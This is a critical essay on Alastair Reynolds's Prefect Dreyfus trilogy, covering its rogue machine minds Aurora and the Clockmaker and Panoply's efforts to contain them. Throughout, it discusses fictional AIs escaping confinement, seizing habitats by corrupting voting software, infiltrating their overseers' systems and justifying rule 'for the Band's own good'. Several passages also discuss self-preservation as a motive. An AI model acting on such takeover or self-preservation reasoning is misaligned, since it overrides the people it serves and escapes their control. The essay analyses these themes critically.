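# Aurora and the Clockmaker: rogue machine intelligences in Alastair Reynolds's Prefect Dreyfus novels

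## What are the Prefect Dreyfus novels, and what counts as a mind in them?

The Prefect Dreyfus novels are three science-fiction detective stories by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds: *The Prefect* (2007), *Elysium Fire* (2018) and *Machine Vendetta* (2024). According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Reynolds, Alastair*, he worked as a physicist and astronomer at a European Space Agency research centre in the Netherlands from 1991 to 2004. He published his first novel, *Revelation Space*, in 2000. The trilogy follows Panoply, a small police force that protects voting in a ring of ten thousand space habitats. Its officers, called prefects, face two machine minds, Aurora and the Clockmaker, which they can neither destroy nor hold. Both began as copies of human beings, so the difference between a person, a copy of a person and a good imitation of one matters in all three plots.

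### The three books

The trilogy is set in the 2420s and early 2430s, near the beginning of a larger future history called the Revelation Space universe. Readers of the other novels already know that a nanotechnological virus, the Melding Plague, will wreck the habitats some eighty years later. In *Russell Letson Reviews Elysium Fire by Alastair Reynolds*, Letson likens the experience to reading an Arthurian adventure while knowing what awaits Lancelot and Guinevere.

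In July 2017, Reynolds announced in *Elysium Fire and a new title for The Prefect* (2017) that the first book, *The Prefect*, would be reissued as *Aurora Rising*. He had come to think the original title one of his weaker ones, and a poor one for suggesting that the Panoply stories form "a sort of universe within a universe". The publisher, Gollancz, scheduled the paperback reissue for that November (*Welcome to The Inspector Dreyfuss Emergencies*, 2017). In *Machine Vendetta by Alastair Reynolds*, the reviewer Ben Jeapes guesses that Reynolds may also have realised who the main players of the series would be. The guess is fair, since Jeapes reads all three books as ultimately about the clash between Aurora and the Clockmaker.

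Reynolds did not plan a trilogy from the start. In a 2018 Barnes & Noble interview, *Alastair Reynolds on Returning to Revelation Space in Elysium Fire*, he mentioned loose plans for "a book or two more, maybe even three". In November 2022, having just delivered *Machine Vendetta*, he wrote that it was the last word on Dreyfus and the Revelation Space universe "for the foreseeable". Under the same post, he softened this, ruling out only more Revelation Space novels for now, which leaves room for a short story or novella. The SF Encyclopedia entry, updated in January 2026, lists no later Dreyfus novel.

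The hero, Tom Dreyfus, is a dogged and rather tired prefect with some thirty years of service. His deputies are Thalia Ng, an expert on the voting machinery, and Sparver Bancal, a hyperpig (a cross between pig and human with human-level intelligence). Jane Aumonier, one of Dreyfus's oldest friends, commands Panoply as supreme prefect. Sheridan Gaffney, the senior prefect who runs Internal Security, is a traitor.

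In *The Prefect*, someone burns open a habitat called the Ruskin-Sartorious Bubble and kills the 960 people inside. The inquiry leads Dreyfus to Aurora. With Gaffney's help, she uses a software upgrade that Ng has innocently installed to seize four habitats, then turns them into factories for war machines. Panoply is losing when Dreyfus finds the Clockmaker, a murderous machine that the public believes was destroyed, and tells it what Aurora is doing. The Clockmaker escapes into the data networks and fights her there, and her attack collapses.

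*Elysium Fire* opens two years later. Citizens are dying as the implants in their heads overheat, an epidemic that Panoply code-names wildfire. Meanwhile the demagogue Devon Garlin, one of twin brothers from a founding family of Yellowstone's capital, exploits public anger over Panoply's handling of the first crisis as he urges habitats to leave its jurisdiction. Reynolds presented the book as an entirely different story from its predecessor.

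*Machine Vendetta* starts with the death of Ingvar Tench, an experienced prefect who walks almost unarmed into a habitat hostile to Panoply. According to Publishers Weekly, a series of terrorist attacks is under way at the same time, and the two machine minds each approach Dreyfus with warnings. Catopsis, a project to trap both minds, lies behind these events. It began inside Panoply, stopped, and then resumed in secret.

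### The Glitter Band and its police

About 100 million people live in the Glitter Band, a ring of habitats around the planet Yellowstone in the Epsilon Eridani system. Each habitat chooses its own laws, customs and punishments. Reynolds's short story *Open and Shut* (2018), set a few months after the first novel, mentions abundant utopias, rustic pre-industrial throwbacks and "Voluntary Tyrannies".

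Voting and a shared data network hold these societies together. Citizens vote through neural implants in thousands of polls a day on the affairs of the whole Band, though most people let automatic routines in the implant answer for them and attend only to the polls that matter. In each habitat, a large computer called the polling core sends out the questions and returns the answers. The shared network, called abstraction, also provides virtual reality, and every citizen has a right to use it. A short set of rules, the Common Articles, protects both the vote and access to abstraction, and Panoply exists to enforce those rules.

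Panoply does almost nothing besides protect the vote and the network. Murder, theft and cruelty inside a habitat are matters for the local constables, if the habitat has any. Martin Lewis, reviewing the first book for Strange Horizons, reduces Panoply's remit to a single law, that every citizen must have the vote. In practice the prefects do more, and Popular Science Books' *Machine Vendetta (SF)* (2024) calls them "a sort of inter-habitat FBI". But they have no authority to stop an abuse that doesn't affect the vote or the network, and they must ask the voters before carrying guns. Gaffney, himself a prefect, enters Aurora's service partly because he has spent years watching wrongs he has no power to prevent.

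Panoply, by contrast, punishes vote-rigging severely. Its gravest penalty short of destroying a habitat is lockdown, which seals everyone inside and cuts all travel and communication. In the opening chapter of Reynolds's *Aurora Rising* (2020 edition), Dreyfus reads a charge of tampering to the ruler of House Perigal, warns that the lockdown could last a century, and gives the residents six hundred seconds to send messages to people outside. Ng protests that some of the people trapped were only visiting and that some could die without their medical programmes. Sparver answers that anyone who dislikes the risk should "do the homework on your habitat".

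*Open and Shut* shows the consequences of a lockdown. Pietr Chertoff, master of a habitat with fewer than five thousand residents, had found a flaw in the voting system's error handling. When a vote arrived corrupted, the system discarded it and asked for a fresh copy, but Chertoff tricked it into counting both. With some two hundred friends doing the same in close polls, he could swing results, and he sold them for cash. Dreyfus, then new to his rank, locked the habitat down for forty years. Halfway through, he returned for the inspection that prefects call an open-and-shut and found the survivors cold, hungry and living in permanent twilight. A one-legged man in rags helped him around, believing that the forty years were over, and Dreyfus did not correct him. Dreyfus left the lockdown in place because conditions had not fallen below the threshold for release.

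Dreyfus defends the sentence on grounds of "due diligence", arguing that the residents saw rivers of molten gold in the palace grounds and should have asked where the money came from. When Aumonier asks about those who were merely naive or too trusting, he offers only regret and the claim that half-measures would not work. She also upholds the policy, although her own first lockdown ended far worse. When she returned, only a few gangs of feral children remained out of three thousand people; the rest had starved or eaten one another. Reynolds has the same two officers voice both the doubts and the defence, and neither proposes to abolish lockdown.

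Reviewers disagree about what to call this order. Letson, reviewing *Elysium Fire* in Locus magazine, describes a "radically voluntarist" system and quotes a character's praise of it as "anarchy within sensible limits". In a later review of *Machine Vendetta*, he calls the framework "radically volunteerist-libertarian". Michael Grossberg, in *Alastair Reynolds' Machine Vendetta blends space opera and a police procedural*, objects to that phrase. Grossberg founded the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gives awards to fiction about liberty, and he thinks the Glitter Band is neither fully voluntary nor radically libertarian. He argues that constant majority voting can itself become a tyranny, and that consent is genuine only where people stay free to refuse and to leave. He points to a habitat in one of the earlier books, a "voluntary tyranny" whose citizens cannot escape.

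According to Jeapes, the Band's logic is that Panoply makes sure democratic rights are available to anyone who wants to use them. Beyond that, people may choose to be oppressed, as long as nobody coerces them.

Much of this dispute arises because Letson and Grossberg are discussing different relationships. Letson's label suits the relationship between a habitat and the Band, since each society sets its own rules. Grossberg is concerned with the relationship between a person and a habitat, and I think his view is the stronger one there. Someone who freely enters a voluntary tyranny meets Jeapes's condition on arrival. If that person wants to leave a year later and can't, the condition is no longer met, but Panoply will still do nothing as long as the person can vote. Lockdown relies on the same weak notion of consent, because it treats living in a place, or even visiting it, as acceptance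 of whatever punishment its rulers may earn.

### Copies, imitations and the Eighty

The people of the Glitter Band live alongside several kinds of simulated person, which Reynolds sorts into levels. He defines these levels in his *Glossary for the REVELATION SPACE universe*, a memory aid that he describes as a work in progress.

An alpha-level simulation contains an exact or nearly exact representation of a particular person's detailed brain structure. It is interactive and can keep evolving after the copy is made. A beta-level simulation uses software to imitate a real person and does not require a copy of their brain. A gamma-level simulation represents a fictitious personality.

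The glossary describes both alphas and betas as "Turing compliant", a reference to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation. Gammas need not meet that standard. Because alphas and betas can both converse like humans, talking to a simulation will not reliably show which of the two it is. They differ in how they came to exist and in what produces their conversation.

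Reynolds says little about legal standing. A beta-level "enjoys little or no legal protection under most authorities". The entries for alphas and gammas contain no such statement, but this doesn't prove that alphas have full rights. The entry for "eraserhead" suggests that they don't, because it defines one as an agent with the authority to impound and delete all extant simulations of a felon, with no exception for alphas.

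The murders at Ruskin-Sartorious show what the distinction means in practice. When Aumonier sends Dreyfus to the wreck, she thinks everyone is probably dead but hopes for "beta-level recoverables". He and Sparver recover some and question them about the days before the attack; one of these conversations turns to the Clockmaker. The betas are useful witnesses because they can speak in the victim's manner and pass on what the victim is known to have done and said. But if the victim had kept a secret and never spoken of it or acted on it, a beta could only guess at it, as an actor might after years of studying the part. An alpha ought to have the secret, because it has the brain structure in which the memory was stored. In *Elysium Fire* Dreyfus again interviews the betas of the dead, this time the victims of wildfire, and the imitation is often enough for a detective. An interview cannot settle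 the harder question of whether a beta is someone who can be harmed or helped.

Alphas are much rarer in these stories because of a disaster known as the Eighty. Some decades before the first novel, researchers under Calvin Sylveste, a scientist from one of Yellowstone's powerful families, revived the old idea of copying a living human into a computer. The fullest short account is in *Diamond Dogs*, a 2001 novella that opens the publisher's extract from Reynolds's *The Revelation Space Collection Volume 1* (2025). The scan killed its subjects, but people still volunteered. The parents of the novella's narrator, Richard Swift, were among the first, and they also gave Sylveste political protection when a lobby of genetic engineers opposed the work. Their simulations were among the first to crash, less than fourteen months after their scans, and nobody could restart any of the simulations that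 failed.

When the copies stopped, the experiment looked like a complete failure because each volunteer had already died on the day of the scan. An ordinary backup can crash without harming the original, but here the copy was the only form in which the volunteer could be said to go on. The glossary refers to the "eighty victims" of a failed experiment, and Swift visits his parents at a shrine.

Even so, Reynolds left room for survivors. Swift says that most of the Eighty had succumbed and that "only a handful remained unaffected". In the same scene he meets an old friend, Roland Childe, who was officially listed among the dead and whom Swift had believed dead too. Childe had bribed minor figures in the project, supplied a corpse and used the catastrophe to disappear. In *The Prefect*, Panoply discovers that Aurora was one of the copies everyone had believed lost.

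## Who are Aurora and the Clockmaker, and what does each want?

Aurora Nerval-Lermontov was a daughter of a rich family before she became one of the Eighty. According to TV Tropes' *Revelation Space* page, the simulations of the Eighty either became corrupted or went irreversibly insane. Hers escaped into the data networks and hid there for decades. By the time of *The Prefect*, Aurora has a secret base, an ally high up in Panoply and a plan to take over the Glitter Band.

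Sarah Deeming, reviewing *Machine Vendetta* for the British Fantasy Society, adds that the copy was supposed to go into an artificial body but escaped those constraints. This helps explain why Aurora is so hard to police. A prefect could lock up a mind confined to one body, but Aurora's is spread through the networks of ten thousand habitats and has no single location.

Since alpha-levels keep evolving, decades of freedom could also have made the copy very different from the original woman. In its description of *The Prefect*, the publisher Hachette says Aurora "may once have been human but certainly isn't now". Alternatively, if some of the Eighty went mad instead of crashing, Aurora may be one of them. Her hunger for power would then be a result of damage from the procedure, and a poor guide to the person Sylveste scanned.

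*Machine Vendetta* returns to Aurora's origins. Dreyfus and Thalia Ng follow clues to them because the facts might give Panoply a chance against her, according to SciFi Mind's review, *Machine Vendetta by Alastair Reynolds*.

### The takeover

Aurora's first step was to look into the future. Dreyfus and Sparver used the communication records of the destroyed Ruskin-Sartorious habitat to trace her base to an asteroid belonging to the Nerval-Lermontov family. They fought past its defences and found a starship trapped inside. The crew were Conjoiners, a faction of humans who link their minds directly to one another. One of them, Clepsydra, had got loose and was hiding. She told Dreyfus that Aurora had enslaved the crew and was forcing them to use Exordium to see the future.

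Reynolds's glossary describes Exordium as a secret Conjoiner project concerned with "acausal signalling". It lets people in the present receive information from the future. Using it also starts a new timeline, in which those who know the forecast can act to avoid what it describes. The captive Conjoiners foresaw a future in ruins.

The second step was to corrupt the voting machinery. The House Perigal case had exposed a loophole in the polling software, and Ng offered to help install the correction in four habitats, according to SFcrowsnest's *Aurora Rising by Alastair Reynolds book review*. The correction let Aurora in. The four habitats had different kinds of society, according to Patterns in Randomness' *The Prefect Aurora Rising* (2024), but this didn't protect them because they all relied on the same sort of polling core.

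The novel's opening chapter, published in German in Reynolds's *Aurora* (2011), shows some of what a polling core controls. At House Perigal, Ng speaks a one-time password and gets six hundred seconds of unrestricted access. She then cuts the whole habitat off from outside abstraction with a single order. She tells Sparver that anyone who tries to get round her block will have a dead core, and will be lucky if life support still works. Someone who can corrupt a core can isolate a habitat before its people know anything is wrong.

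Aurora did this in all four habitats. Access to information shut down, and then the servitors, the robots that serve these societies, began rounding up and killing citizens. Reynolds defines a servitor as an autonomous robot "usually lacking free-will", so they had little capacity to resist Aurora's control. In the last habitat, Ng and a group of survivors barricaded themselves in the tower that housed the polling core.

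Outside the tower, the servitors were building war machines called weevils from plans that Gaffney had stolen. Weevils cross to another habitat, destroy it and convert it into more weevils, which then attack the next one. The prefects simulated the war and found they had virtually no chance of winning.

When the weevils were already moving, Aurora contacted Panoply and demanded that the prefects stand down. She said she was taking over the Glitter Band for its own good, but Jane Aumonier refused.

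### Is Aurora right?

Aurora's claim to rule rests on three premises:

1. A disaster is going to destroy the Glitter Band.
2. Only Aurora can prevent it.
3. She can prevent it only by ruling.

The first premise is true within the fiction. In 2510 the Melding Plague, which is probably alien, ends the golden age to which the Band belongs. Fantasy Literature's *The Prefect by Alastair Reynolds* points out that the main trilogy shows only the Band's wrecked aftermath. Those books came out between 2000 and 2003, so many readers of *The Prefect* in 2007 could recognise what the Conjoiners had seen. That they saw the plague is an inference, though a safe one; Geek Chocolate's *Machine Vendetta* says the long-predicted threat is "presumed" to be the plague.

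Dreyfus also has good evidence for the forecast, because Clepsydra tells him the danger is real even though she has reason to discredit her jailer. Reynolds's heroes therefore can't take the easiest way of answering a tyrant, which is to say that the emergency is invented.

The second premise is much weaker. The plague attacks only nanotechnology, as TV Tropes notes, and doesn't affect people who have none in their bodies. Reynolds's glossary includes terms for life after the plague, such as "Hermetics", who keep their implants and protect themselves by staying inside sealed armour, and the "Rust Belt", the ring of mostly ruined habitats still in orbit. The disaster is terrible, but people survive it, some with fairly simple precautions.

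A society with eighty years' notice might have done better still, provided the forecast was detailed enough to show what was coming. It could have studied the threat or phased out the vulnerable machines. Phasing them out would have been very disruptive, since even voting depends on implants. The citizens might have refused, but nobody gave them the choice.

Exordium counts against Aurora because she kept its forecast to herself when others could have used it too. She held the Conjoiners in secret, sent a ship to destroy the asteroid once Dreyfus had found it, and benefited when Gaffney murdered Clepsydra inside Panoply. If Aurora was the only one in a position to save the Band, that was partly her own doing. The plague's arrival in 2510 does not vindicate her, since the Band's failure to save itself after rejecting her doesn't show that she would have succeeded.

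On the third premise, even a uniquely capable mind could advise without governing. Aurora could have published the forecast and her plan, then asked for a vote. Her best answer is that voters are slow, distracted and unwilling to make sacrifices for a disaster eighty years off. That might justify coercion after they had heard the warning and refused to act, but it can't justify starting with a massacre.

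Panoply's own record complicates the appeal to consent. During the crisis, the citizens voted against letting the prefects use heavy weapons, but Panoply used them anyway, so both sides overrode the voters in order to save them.

But Panoply wanted the weapons for one emergency, and afterwards it had to face the public anger that Devon Garlin exploits in *Elysium Fire*. Grossberg quotes a prefect in *Machine Vendetta* who says of overreaching that "we stand to be checked", but nobody could have checked Aurora if she had won.

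Her methods are a separate objection. Saving a hundred million people could justify the deaths in a few habitats only if there were an upper limit on the killing, and there is none with a weapon that turns habitats into more weapons. Aurora was also using up the habitats she promised to preserve. She had Ruskin-Sartorious and its people destroyed because she believed that the Clockmaker, the only intelligence in the Band capable of defeating her, was hidden there, not because their deaths would stop a plague.

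That killing is also evidence about her motives, which descriptions of her disagree on. Hachette gives her a political belief, that the people of the Band should no longer be in charge of their own destiny. Deeming credits her with "malice", and the publisher's blurb on the German edition goes further, describing an artificial intelligence driven by a deadly hatred of humanity. Hatred is hard to reconcile with a plan to save the Band, and self-preservation fits better. The Geek Chocolate reviewer observes that both machine minds depend on the Glitter Band for their operating environment. A plague that wrecked the Band's machines would therefore threaten Aurora too. She could sincerely want to prevent the disaster and still care very little about the people.

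One reader on LibraryThing's page for *The Prefect* says the novel raises the question of whether a benevolent tyranny is better than anarchic collapse, and is glad that Reynolds leaves readers to decide. That framing is too favorable to Aurora because it assumes she is benevolent.

### A life without hard choices

*Machine Vendetta* adds a gentler approach. Grossberg reports that someone tempts the people of the Band with a life in which they no longer have "to make hard choices" or bear "the drudgery of responsibility". He does not say who makes the offer, so attributing it to Aurora is an inference. It fits her wish to take decisions out of the citizens' hands, and it would be an odd promise from the Clockmaker.

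If the offer is Aurora's, the argument changes, because an offer requires consent. The Band already lets people give up a great deal. Besides the voluntary tyrannies, the SFcrowsnest reviewer mentions citizens who have opted for a permanent vegetative state. Some of those who already leave their everyday votes to automatic routines would surely let a ruler make their remaining decisions, and it is not obvious why they shouldn't under the Band's own principles.

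People who accepted Aurora's rule could not later withdraw their consent. Grossberg sees tyranny beneath its gentle appearance. A citizen who tires of an ordinary tyrant can at least hope for rescue if the tyrant interferes with the vote. Under Aurora there would be no Panoply to rescue anyone and no habitat beyond her reach. People would also be relying on the word of a ruler who had already killed citizens on a large scale, and nobody could enforce her promises.

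### The Clockmaker

The Clockmaker first appeared as an apparently alien machine in a research centre in the Glitter Band, where it made clocks. It then went on a killing spree, and the authorities supposedly destroyed it with nuclear weapons. It does not argue that it should rule anyone.

One of the Clockmaker's victims is Aumonier, the chief of Panoply. *Aurora Rising* (2017), a post on the blog Last Page Books, describes a parasitic device on her neck that could kill her at any minute, and a reader in LibraryCat's *The Prefect* says the Clockmaker put her in that danger. This is the plainest sign in the first book that the Clockmaker is cruel for the sake of cruelty, because it could have killed her but instead left her alive under a threat that has outlasted its own supposed destruction.

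Dreyfus learns what the Clockmaker is in an abandoned colony on Yellowstone, where a secret Panoply unit called Firebrand is hiding it. The Clockmaker tells him that it is Philip Lascaille, whom readers of *Revelation Space* know for his encounter with the Shrouders. Reynolds defines these as the "hypothetical" alien builders of the Shrouds, which are star-sized structures. TV Tropes describes the space around a Shroud as so unstable that it tears approaching ships apart. After Lascaille came back from one, others scanned him and sent the copy to the Shrouders, who remade it as the Clockmaker. People later believed, wrongly, that he had killed himself.

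Dreyfus promises the Clockmaker that he will bring those responsible for Lascaille's death to justice, a promise that would mean nothing to a machine that cared only for killing. The Clockmaker then knocks him out but leaves him alive, though it had no need to. It evidently wants a reckoning for Lascaille and can spare a person who might deliver one. The LibraryThing reader takes the book to be about whether revenge and justice can ever be the same, and the Clockmaker raises that question more sharply than any other character. Its grievance over Lascaille's death does not explain why it murdered people who had nothing to do with it.

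*Machine Vendetta* suggests that the grievance was not the Clockmaker's only motive. At Carcasstown, where workers break up old ships for parts, the Clockmaker starts making "glittering death machines" and, in the Geek Chocolate reviewer's words, returns to "its old routines of murder and chaos".

Much about the Clockmaker remains unclear. The blogger at Last Page Books calls Lascaille's fate and his meeting with the Shrouders an enigma even after the first novel. It is unclear what the aliens wanted when they remade him, or whether they understood that they were handling a copy of a person. The Clockmaker's cruelty might come from the aliens, from what Lascaille suffered, or from an accident in the remaking. The clocks also lack a clear explanation.

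### How the two compare

Jeapes describes one of the pair as sadistic and anti-life, and the other as "merely megalomaniacal". The first is plainly the Clockmaker. "Merely" is a strange word for Aurora, who comes much closer to conquering the Band, but the two do differ in why they kill. Aurora kills people who stand in the way of something she wants, while killing seems to be part of what the Clockmaker wants. A threat or a bargain might therefore restrain Aurora, at least for a while, but is much less likely to work on the Clockmaker.

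They also developed differently. Aurora volunteered for her scan and then remade herself over decades of freedom. The Clockmaker is a copy of Lascaille that aliens remade. The SciFi Mind reviewer stresses that other parties misused both copies, and likens their twisted drives and plans for revenge to today's worries about generative AI. The comparison fits the danger they pose, but unlike generative AI, each began as a particular person with a life and enemies.

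In *The Prefect*, Aurora is already everywhere in the networks, while the Clockmaker is an object that Firebrand can pack up and move between hiding places. The Clockmaker then uploads itself into the networks to fight her. By *Machine Vendetta*, both can enter any software or simulation and infiltrate Panoply at will.

Each uses this access to speak to Dreyfus. Aurora does so through the implants of his wife, who is recovering in a rehabilitation habitat. The Clockmaker appears as a hooded figure in the Necropolis, the part of Panoply that stores simulations of the dead for questioning. Aurora warns Dreyfus that the Clockmaker means to capture her and then control the whole system unopposed. The Clockmaker gives him an ultimatum that he must contain and destroy Aurora. Neither is a reliable witness, but Aurora's claim is more suspect because she has tried to take control of the system herself.

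Jeapes finds both machines' attachment to Dreyfus strange and wonders whether some vestige of the people they once were remains in their algorithms. The evidence is better for the Clockmaker, which gives Lascaille's name as its own and wants justice for his death. A machine with nothing of Lascaille left in it would have no reason to care. Aurora hid in her family's asteroid, but she may have chosen it only because it was private and available. The clues to her past in *Machine Vendetta* are more suggestive, because knowing who she was might give the prefects some hold over her. That hold could depend on what remains of her human character, or only on a flaw in how somebody built the copy.

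## How does Panoply try to contain them, and why does it keep failing?

Panoply is tiny for the job. Early in *Machine Vendetta*, Thalia Ng tells the survivor of a bombing that "there are just a thousand of us", which is one prefect for every ten habitats, or every hundred thousand citizens. Their standard weapon, a semi-autonomous electronic whip called the whiphound, is no use against a mind in a data network. Because Panoply can't overpower either machine, most of its attempts at containment depend on secrecy, which itself causes much of the damage.

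### Bombing the institute

Panoply made its first attempt roughly a decade before *The Prefect*, when it used nuclear weapons on the research institute where the Clockmaker had appeared and was killing people. Bombing made some sense against an enemy with one body in one location, though it endangered anyone still inside. Dreyfus's wife was caught up in the disaster and survived, but well over fifteen years later she is still recovering in a rehabilitation habitat.

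Jane Aumonier also lives with the consequences, because the device that the Clockmaker fixed to her neck could still kill her. She floats weightless in the middle of her office. When Dreyfus reports to her in the second chapter of Reynolds's first Dreyfus novel, a "safe-distance tether" jerks him to a halt halfway to her. He finds it hard to remember how she looked when she laughed.

Part of the Clockmaker survived the bombs, and Panoply recovered the remains. The public still believed the machine was gone, so nobody outside Panoply could ask who was keeping it or where.

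### Firebrand's prisoner

Panoply created Firebrand, an ultra-secret unit, to study what was left. Aumonier later ordered the unit to close, but its members kept working and hid the Clockmaker in the Ruskin-Sartorious Bubble. The habitat made a good hiding place because it had never attracted Panoply's attention and took only a small part in the shared network.

Aurora found out anyway. She used the flame of a Conjoiner starship's engine to cut the habitat almost in half, killing its 960 residents. Firebrand had learned of the attack in advance and moved the Clockmaker to Yellowstone, but left the residents behind. It is less clear how much its members knew about the scale of the attack. A public warning would have meant explaining why anyone would want to attack such an obscure place.

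Panoply then hid the deaths. Ruskin-Sartorious used the network so little that the prefects could simulate a living habitat, and Aumonier expected the deception to last thirteen to twenty-six hours. Meanwhile, suspicion fell on the *Accompaniment of Shadows*, a starship that had been nearby. Its captain persuaded Dreyfus that the crew were innocent, but other Ultras, the spacefarers who crew such ships, destroyed the ship before he could finish his inquiry. Aumonier told Dreyfus about Firebrand only when the war against Aurora was nearly lost, so until then he didn't know that his own organisation had supplied the motive for the mass murder he was investigating.

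If Firebrand's members had obeyed Aumonier and given up the Clockmaker, Panoply would have had nothing capable of defeating Aurora. But they kept it captive for research, and their disobedience looks wise only because an enemy appeared that it could fight. Keeping it also led to the deaths of the 960 people at Ruskin-Sartorious.

### One machine against the other

Firebrand lost custody of the Clockmaker when Dreyfus met it on Yellowstone. He and Sparver had to fight their way into the colony, and Sheridan Gaffney was on his way there with bombs to destroy the Clockmaker for Aurora. Dreyfus told the Clockmaker about Aurora's attack. It then knocked him out and left, so no one in Panoply formally decided to release it.

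This was the only attempt in the first novel that stopped Aurora. Once she had to fight the Clockmaker in the networks, she could no longer control her weevils properly, and the prefects and Ultras together began destroying them. But Panoply had released the Clockmaker from confinement in a known place, leaving a second hostile mind in the system that every citizen uses.

The arrangement holds for some years because each machine has to use its strength against the other. Jeapes explains that the two tend not to bother anyone while they are evenly balanced, and a reviewer on NetGalley, a site for advance readers, calls this a "balance of terror".

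Dreyfus helps maintain that balance by making his own bargain. According to the same reviewer, he secretly gave Aurora access to Panoply's computers so that she could wage war on the Clockmaker, and he has felt guilty ever since. The bargain probably dates from the time of *Elysium Fire*, since Aurora was trying to conquer the Band in the first novel. SciFi Empire's *Elysium Fire by Alastair Reynolds Review* reports that she helps the prefects trace the wildfire victims' implants to a defunct clinic called Elysium Heights. A Publishers Weekly notice quoted by Hachette describes an AI in that book which "tempts and mocks Dreyfus".

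Dreyfus had a reason to accept Aurora's help, because people were dying and Panoply did not know why, and a reason to keep her strong enough to occupy the Clockmaker. But he was giving the mind that had nearly destroyed the Glitter Band a way into the police force meant to guard against her, without asking permission. Deeming reads the new crisis in *Machine Vendetta* as directly shaped by Dreyfus's earlier decisions about Aurora. By then someone can reach so far into Panoply's systems that the prefects no longer know what is real. Whether or not the intruder uses the access Dreyfus granted, that access makes it much harder to rule Aurora out.

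### Catopsis and the death of Ingvar Tench

Catopsis was meant to capture both machines, so that Panoply would no longer depend on the balance between them. Pauline Morgan's review in SFcrowsnest, *Machine Vendetta (The Prefect Dreyfus Emergencies 3) by Alastair Reynolds (book review)*, gives the fullest account. A group of Panoply scientists began the project but stopped after concluding that their system would not work and would probably make matters worse. Another group later restarted it in secret. Much of this happens between the novels. One Goodreads reader was puzzled that the characters in *Machine Vendetta* constantly refer to an attempt, four years earlier, to deal with the two machines, although no previous book had described it.

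Dreyfus was investigating around the same time. According to Hachette's description, an inquiry linked to one of his most dangerous adversaries "got a little too personal", so he arranged for Ingvar Tench to continue it for him. A NetGalley reviewer identifies the subject of Tench's inquiry as Catopsis.

Tench's death shows how little control Panoply has left over its own machines. In the opening chapters, a late change to her schedule sends her to inspect the polling core of Transtromer, a habitat so ordinary that she can't remember hearing of it. She docks at a cold, damp, deserted hub with no other ships, and makes excuses for each thing that looks wrong. Her ship has actually taken her to Stadler-Kremeniev, which is on Panoply's watchlist. Aumonier sees this from her office and calls, but Tench doesn't answer. The dock staff try to steer the ship away but can't. Dreyfus, the nearest prefect,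 is twenty minutes away.

Publishers Weekly says that she meets "a grisly end" and that Dreyfus sets out to find her murderer. Her colleagues at first attribute her death to recklessness or suicide, because she appears to have chosen to go in alone.

A hyperpig prefect named Mizler Cranach was probably an earlier victim. Six months before, he had used his ship's weapons on Valsko-Venev, the forest habitat of a people known as the lemurs. The attack lasted ninety seconds, and he died in it. It looked like revenge for the habitat's past mistreatment of hyperpigs, but Ng finds a connection between his case and Tench's, and a NetGalley reviewer says that Tench's ship was not the only one hacked.

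By the time anyone suspects this, his supposed crime has set off real reprisals. Someone sends a capsule carrying four hyperpigs with firebombs implanted in their bodies to Mercy Sphere, a refuge where humans and hyperpigs live as equals. The Mendicants who run it open the capsule to help them, and the bombs go off. The refuge had been asking for protection for six months, but Panoply had too few prefects to guard every possible target.

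### The argument against the trap

Jeapes gives the central objection to Catopsis. The programme would be safe if it contained both machines equally, but if it let one gain the upper hand, "no one benefits". Each machine is the only thing keeping the other in check, so catching one first would free the other.

Even if the trap had a 90 per cent chance of catching each machine, and the two chances were independent, it would catch both only 81 per cent of the time. It would miss both 1 per cent of the time and catch exactly one, the disastrous outcome, 18 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance for each, the disaster would happen half the time. Such a trap would be more dangerous than one that never worked, which would at least leave the two enemies facing each other.

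Aurora and the Clockmaker have each already tried to turn Dreyfus against the other, and each would gladly see Catopsis capture only its rival. Since both can enter Panoply's systems, either might discover the trap and alter it to work against the other. The builders could then be helping one of the machines while believing they were about to capture both.

The objection assumes, first, that the machines are about equally strong. If one is already winning, leaving them alone will also end with a single machine in charge. Dreyfus's bargain makes equality doubtful, because he gave Aurora access specifically to help her fight. Perhaps she needed it, in which case the balance depended on a human secretly supporting one side.

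It also assumes that the stalemate will last. Even a 2 per cent chance of it breaking each year would add up to about an 80 per cent chance over eighty years. In *Machine Vendetta* the stalemate is already failing. The two machines could also agree to end their war and share the networks between them, and Panoply could not prevent it.

The people who revived Catopsis had a case. A hundred million citizens were living at the mercy of two killers, protected only by the killers' hatred of each other, and nobody had asked those citizens whether they accepted the risk. The secrecy was also defensible, because Aurora could read anything in Panoply's files and would have learned of the project if it had been properly reported.

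The group had no good answer to the original scientists, who had an obvious interest in success but still concluded that the trap would do harm, and stopped. Anyone who wanted to overrule them needed a better design and somebody competent to look for its flaws. The group could have done that work on paper, in a closed room, with Aumonier present. Instead it hid from her as well as from the machines, and lost the people most likely to notice a mistake. Tench was one of those people, and Morgan understands the novel to imply that she may have seen something that threatened the group. If its members had her killed for it, it is hard to accept that they were protecting the public from murderers.

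One NetGalley reviewer says the group also wrongly believes it can trap the machines, which leaves the whole system at great risk.

### How *Machine Vendetta* ends

Reviewers are careful not to reveal the last pages, but their hints fit together fairly well. A Goodreads reader quotes a speaker who at some point addresses the citizens as a ruler already in power: "There'll be no need for voting now, so I've lifted that burden from you." The speaker also promises that they won't have to worry about the future. This sounds like Aurora, who justified her first takeover by forecasting disaster, and it suggests that she wins, at least temporarily.

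Geek Chocolate's reviewer says that the Clockmaker's weapon-making at Carcasstown cannot be allowed to spread beyond that habitat, that sacrifices are necessary, and that "the response is nuclear". The phrase may be figurative. If it is literal, Panoply ends the trilogy by using the same weapon it used on the institute, again because the Clockmaker has put its work in a single place that a bomb can reach.

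Another Goodreads reader says that Aumonier and Dreyfus devise the final solution together, but didn't think the book had set it up. A third found the closing "chess match" too complicated to follow. Popular Science Books found that the ending ties everything up almost too neatly in just a few pages. Reviewers generally agree that the conflict between the machines ends, and that at least one well-liked character who had come through the earlier books unharmed dies in it.

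Dreyfus's fate is less clear. Deeming was certain that readers would not see him again "as we currently know him". Geek Chocolate's reviewer doubts that there can be another Dreyfus story "barring a miracle circumventing the speed of light". Ships in this universe travel slower than light, so anyone who travels to another star is gone for decades. Most likely, Dreyfus leaves the system for good, perhaps as part of the solution. Panoply survives, but its authority is badly weakened.

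### Who checks Panoply?

In theory, the citizens limit what Panoply can do. Letson describes the prefects' powers as "precisely circumscribed", and the clearest limit is the public vote on heavy weapons. The prefects ignored that vote in the first novel.

With the weevils spreading, it is hard to say that Panoply should have obeyed the voters. But it had a weak claim to overrule them for failing to understand the danger, because it had withheld the facts they needed to judge it. It had faked the continued existence of a dead habitat and concealed the Clockmaker's survival. In *Elysium Fire*, it again withholds information, keeping the wildfire deaths quiet for fear of panic.

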